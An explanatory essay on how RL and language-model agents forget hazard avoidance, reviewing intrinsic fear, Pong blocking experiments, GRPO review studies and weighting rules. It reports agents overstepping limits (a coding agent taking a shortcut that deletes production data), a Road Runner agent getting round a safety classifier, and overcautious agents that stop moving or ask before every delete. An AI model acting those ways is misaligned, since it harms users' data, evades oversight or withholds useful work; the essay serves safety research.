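An agent that stores its values in a table does not have this problem, because each state has its own entry and the low value of the shortcut stays in the table however long the agent avoids it. A network computes all its values from the same parameters, so one update on a file-editing task might slightly raise the value of loading production credentials, and thousands of such updates can add up.

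Storing past experience only delays the loss. Many agents train from a *replay buffer*, which holds their most recent experience. A buffer of 10,000 episodes from the first coding agent, with p = 0.5, contains about 101 ambiguous deletes. If the next agent never takes the shortcut, its first 10,000 episodes replace all of the old ones and contain only about two ambiguous deletes, from the careful route. If the developer keeps every episode, the old deletes remain but make up an ever smaller share of the data.

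### A separate model of danger

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) demonstrated the problem with a simple game. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the new height. A player who goes past 1 falls off, and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above.

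A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action with a neural network, quickly learned a good policy. With further training, it collapsed into always going right and kept falling off periodically. When balancing a pole on a cart, a DQN settled into failing at a constant rate, although a perfect policy never drops the pole.

The remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network, F, that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. After each catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states go into a safe buffer. F trains on equal numbers from each. The DQN then learns its values from the target

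r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In the pole-balancing task, when F learned to recognise only the last five moves before a failure, its warning often came too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended the danger zone to 20 moves. They also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more and lost fewer lives than a plain DQN. In *Seaquest*, it scored more but lost lives about as often. In *Freeway*, the plain DQN never scored, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to play.

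Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers the agent's reward only slightly if the best ordinary policy rarely enters the danger zone. Let ε be the share of time that this policy spends there, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. With a perfect fear model, the policy that is optimal under the penalty earns on average at most λε less per step than the best ordinary policy. This is because the best ordinary policy would incur an average penalty of at most λε per step, the best penalised policy scores at least as well after penalties, and removing its penalties can only raise its score.

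If ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.0005 at the Atari setting, λ = 0.5, and at most 0.04 at the hill setting, λ = 40. But an agent that administers production databases might have to spend a fifth of its time near danger. At λ = 40 the bound is then 8, which is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 1 per step. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) makes the related objection that penalties based on remembered danger can stop an agent from exploring nearby states at all, whereas a car has to drive among other vehicles.

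The theorem also extends to imperfect fear models. Because F learns from states that earlier policies visited, the bound then includes an additional term for how much the distribution of visited states changes from one policy to the next.

These experiments show that the remedy works, but they are weaker evidence that forgetting was the cause. The researchers also tried sampling catastrophic states more often when they updated the DQN. This should have helped if a shortage of examples were the whole problem, but it did no better than the plain DQN. On the hill, reward rises all the way to the edge, which may mislead a network even when it still trains on some falls. In *Freeway*, the improvement came from faster learning rather than from less forgetting.

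### An agent that had mastered Pong

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested the forgetting explanation more directly. In the game Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. A person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every such move. A classifier trained to imitate the person then took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty for each attempt.

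A second agent received the penalties, but nobody blocked its moves after the initial period. The penalty was larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so entering the zone was never worthwhile. Its rate of catastrophes still levelled off above zero.

To find out why, the researchers counted the blocked agent's attempts per episode. They compared counts with learning on or off, and with the agent choosing actions randomly as usual or always taking the most probable action.

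| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

This makes random action an unlikely explanation. It does not quite establish that missing data was the cause, because freezing a network prevents deterioration from any cause. Policy churn, which Schaul and colleagues found continued even when they froze the distribution of training data, could produce similar swings. A cleaner test would continue training with and without a steady supply of examples of old catastrophes.

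In the study, the person could also collect examples of hazards much faster early in training. While the agent was new, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so the person could label 120 of them in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

### Restarting from failed episodes

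Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, trained a simulated car to reach a target without hitting the walls or another vehicle that moved at random. The car still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. They also attributed these crashes to forgetting, so they stored the starting state of every episode that ended in a negative reward and began some later episodes from these states.

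The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve, possibly for two reasons. A failed episode's starting state can be far from the crash, and the other vehicle may move differently the second time, so many restarts would never have reached the hazard. Average reward is also an imprecise measure of safety, since caution that prevents a few crashes may stop the car from reaching the target in other episodes.

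### Language models and robots

The closest test in language models uses reasoning problems rather than hazards. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines problems that a model had solved in every sampled attempt. GRPO computes its reward gradient by comparing attempts at the same problem, so a problem contributes no gradient when every attempt succeeds. Updates from other problems can still change how the model answers it.

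In 269 of 1,275 later reviews (21%), the model failed at least one attempt at a problem it had previously mastered. Some of these failures are probably noise. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, it has a 66% chance of passing all eight attempts and a 34% chance of failing at least one of the next eight, even if it has forgotten nothing. A more convincing controlled comparison started from the same checkpoint and reviewed mastered problems either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. Retention fell further behind that of immediate review as the delay grew.

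Devoting about 2% of training to reviewing previously mastered problems raised plain GRPO's average score on eight image-reasoning benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%. Shares of 1%, 4% and 10% all gave about 63%. The larger shares may have helped less because review takes the place of new problems.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more complete loss when old data disappeared altogether. A small model learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another, and its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. Also training the model on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself prevented this forgetting. In larger experiments, the most reliable method was to penalise changes in the model's predictions on old data, measured by KL divergence. This failed only when the model had too little spare capacity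 to learn the new material without overwriting the old.

Such a penalty would be useful for hazards because it takes effect as soon as the probabilities change, whereas GRPO gets no signal until the agent fails. If an agent mishandles 1% of staged ambiguous deletes, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a failure. But text the agent generates itself would seldom include situations as rare as the ambiguous delete, so the developer would have to supply the hazards.

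Tool-using agents, however, may retain most of what they learn from safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open-weight models first for safety and then for helpfulness, on simulated tasks that included freeing space on a nearly full disk without deleting important files. On average, the models kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness.

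This is reassuring about one kind of forgetting but does not test the kind that avoidance causes, because both stages used the same tasks and the risky situations never left the data. Plaut also used only one training method and one benchmark, and could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* measured how well safety training in chat models survived later training on ordinary instructions. In those 2026 experiments, a modified objective preserved the safety reward better.

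Results in robotics fit the replay-buffer explanation. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated cars on four kinds of parking in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Two of the three algorithms lost earlier skills when the task changed. The third, SAC, trained from a replay buffer and could still park perpendicularly until about step 1.25 million, when newer experience had largely diluted the old.

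None of these studies follows a language-model agent that learns to avoid a hazard, stops meeting it and then relapses. Some evidence supports each step, but how often the whole cycle occurs in deployed agents is unknown.

### Why the exact frequency can be the wrong weight

The measured hazard frequency is the right number for estimating how much harm the current agent does. It has a weakness as a training weight, because it is low only while the agent keeps avoiding the hazards.

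A simple model shows the effect. Let x be how far the agent's behaviour in the hazardous situation has drifted from the best behaviour, and let w be the weight on that situation. Each update pulls x back by a fraction aw, where a is a constant, while updates for other tasks add random noise with variance s²:

next x = (1 − aw) · x + noise.

If aw is small, the variance of x settles near s²/(2aw). After retraining, the correct frequency requires cutting the weight from 0.0101 to 0.00119, which makes the variance 8.5 times larger and the typical drift 2.9 times larger. With a weight of zero, the drift has no limit. Adding more staged examples and shrinking their weights to match leaves their combined pull unchanged.

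If an agent gets worse at handling a rare situation, little harm results as long as the situation stays rare. Much more harm can result if the agent also gets worse at keeping it rare. Suppose the agent's failure rate in ambiguous deletes rises unnoticed from 0.1 to 0.5, and p then returns from 0.05 to 0.5. The rate of harm rises from 0.000119 to 0.00505, a factor of 42.

A frequency measured while the hazard is rare can also understate the long-run average. An agent that avoids the shortcut for nine months and always takes it in the tenth averages a hazard frequency of 0.00218 over the ten months, about eleven times what a developer would measure in any of the first nine. A developer who remeasured in the tenth month would find the relapse, but only after customers had started to lose data.

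### Rules that do not follow the frequency

A developer can protect the skill in several ways, and most of them need less information about h than an exact weight does.

| Rule | What it protects | Main cost | Does it need h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum weight | Handling of every hazard on the list | Some excess caution when the hazard is rare | Only when h is above the minimum |
| Equal weights | Handling of all listed situations | Severe over-caution if the agent cannot tell them apart | No |
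| Weight by severity | Handling of the worst hazards | The agent may stop doing useful work | No, if severity replaces frequency |
| Limit on failures in hazards | A set failure rate, f | Many staged tests, and slower work if the limit is strict | Only an upper bound |
| Restarts from stored hazards | Recovery, and avoidance if the restart is early enough | Training time and some excess caution | No, unless the developer reweights them |

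**A minimum weight** uses the measured frequency or a fixed floor, whichever is larger. With a floor of 0.005, the coarse agent that must ask before every delete or before none will ask whenever the loss from a wrong deletion exceeds 199 units, although the correct break-even point is 839. But the floor also reduces the swings in hazard frequency caused by the retraining loop. With b = 60 and no floor, the frequency swung between 0.0002 and 0.0118. The 0.005 floor narrows that range to between 0.0048 and 0.0061, and a floor of 0.006 stops the swings completely.

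The right minimum share varies widely. About 2% worked best in Qin and colleagues' reasoning experiments, whereas the 2025 paper *Of Mice and Machines* found that simulated animals learned to avoid a predator best when bad experiences filled half of every training batch. A developer will therefore have to find a suitable share by experiment.

**Equal weights** ended the cycle in Koller and Parr's four-state example, but they have a drastic effect on an agent that must treat different situations the same way. If ambiguous and routine deletes count equally, it will ask before every delete as soon as a wrong deletion is worse than one needless question. The result also depends on how the developer divides situations, since splitting one hazard into ten kinds gives it ten times the influence.

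Intrinsic fear limits this problem by weighting dangerous and safe states equally only in the danger model. This weighting makes the model overestimate danger. If 0.1% of real states are dangerous, a well-fitted model trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states will output 0.9 for a state whose true chance of being dangerous is about 0.9%. But the overestimate affects the policy only through the penalty, whose strength the developer can adjust.

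**Weighting by severity** does not prevent forgetting by itself, because even an enormous penalty has no effect when the training data contain no examples of the hazard. The Pong agent relapsed despite a penalty larger than anything it could win. A severe penalty can also outweigh all other rewards. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) gave an agent 10 points for reaching a goal and took away 1,000 for stepping into lava, which was present in about 6% of episodes. Ordinary PPO and a method designed to avoid risk both mostly learned not to move.

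One agent kept a table of every action that had caused a catastrophe and the state it happened in, and could never take that action in that state again. It learned the best policy. Ten agents that shared one table learned about ten times faster than ten with separate tables. The method requires states that recur exactly and a reliable way to tell which action caused the catastrophe. A coding agent's conversations never repeat word for word, so its developer would need a broader rule, such as requiring approval for any delete command that uses production credentials.

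**A limit on failures in hazards** separates the safety requirement from the average loss. The developer stages each hazard and requires f to stay below a maximum. It is safer to base that maximum on the highest plausible hazard frequency than on the current one. If the developer will accept one wrong deletion in 100,000 episodes, the current h of 0.00119 permits a failure rate of 0.84%. An agent that always took the shortcut would have h = 0.02, which permits only 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the stricter limit, the developer needs about 6,000 staged hazards without a failure, compared with about 360 for the looser limit.

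The limit works only if the hazards stay in the training data or the tests. In experiments with simulated walking robots, the 2025 paper *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* found that Constrained Policy Optimization still forgot earlier tasks after each switch. The average loss was 46.6% on one robot and 15.1% on another. A fixed filter outside the agent cannot forget, but the agent may find hazards that the filter does not recognise. In the game *Road Runner*, an early version of Saunders and colleagues' classifier worked for 16 million frames, until the agent found that it could gain extra points by dying in a new way at the top of the screen.

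**Restarts from stored hazards** are already used to train language models. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to monitor a reasoning model's thoughts during training, cuts them off where they first become unsafe, and restarts the model from that point with a reward for recovering. Qwen3-8B responded safely to 95.1% of one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 82.8% after the same reinforcement learning without restarts. The share of harmless requests it answered fell only from 98.5% to 96.4%. The method needs no estimate of hazard frequency. However, it discards its oldest stored examples first to keep up with the model's current mistakes, so it is not designed to preserve skills against hazards from long ago.

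Robots also need practice recovering from mistakes. *RoboRecover*, a 2026 benchmark, tested six robot policies that succeeded at least 85% of the time from normal starting positions. The best success rate was only 64.4% when the policies started partway through a task that had gone off course. *RoboCoEvo*, a 2026 method, creates more of these off-course positions by slightly shifting the robot and objects around each observed failure, which turns one mistake into several recovery exercises.

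As with other staged episodes, restarting the coding agent at the credential mismatch also lets it practise avoiding the shortcut. A careful agent will then seldom reach the ambiguous delete, so a developer could split the restarts between the two points. The developer could begin with restarts as a small share of training and increase that share whenever the agent fails in a situation it used to handle.
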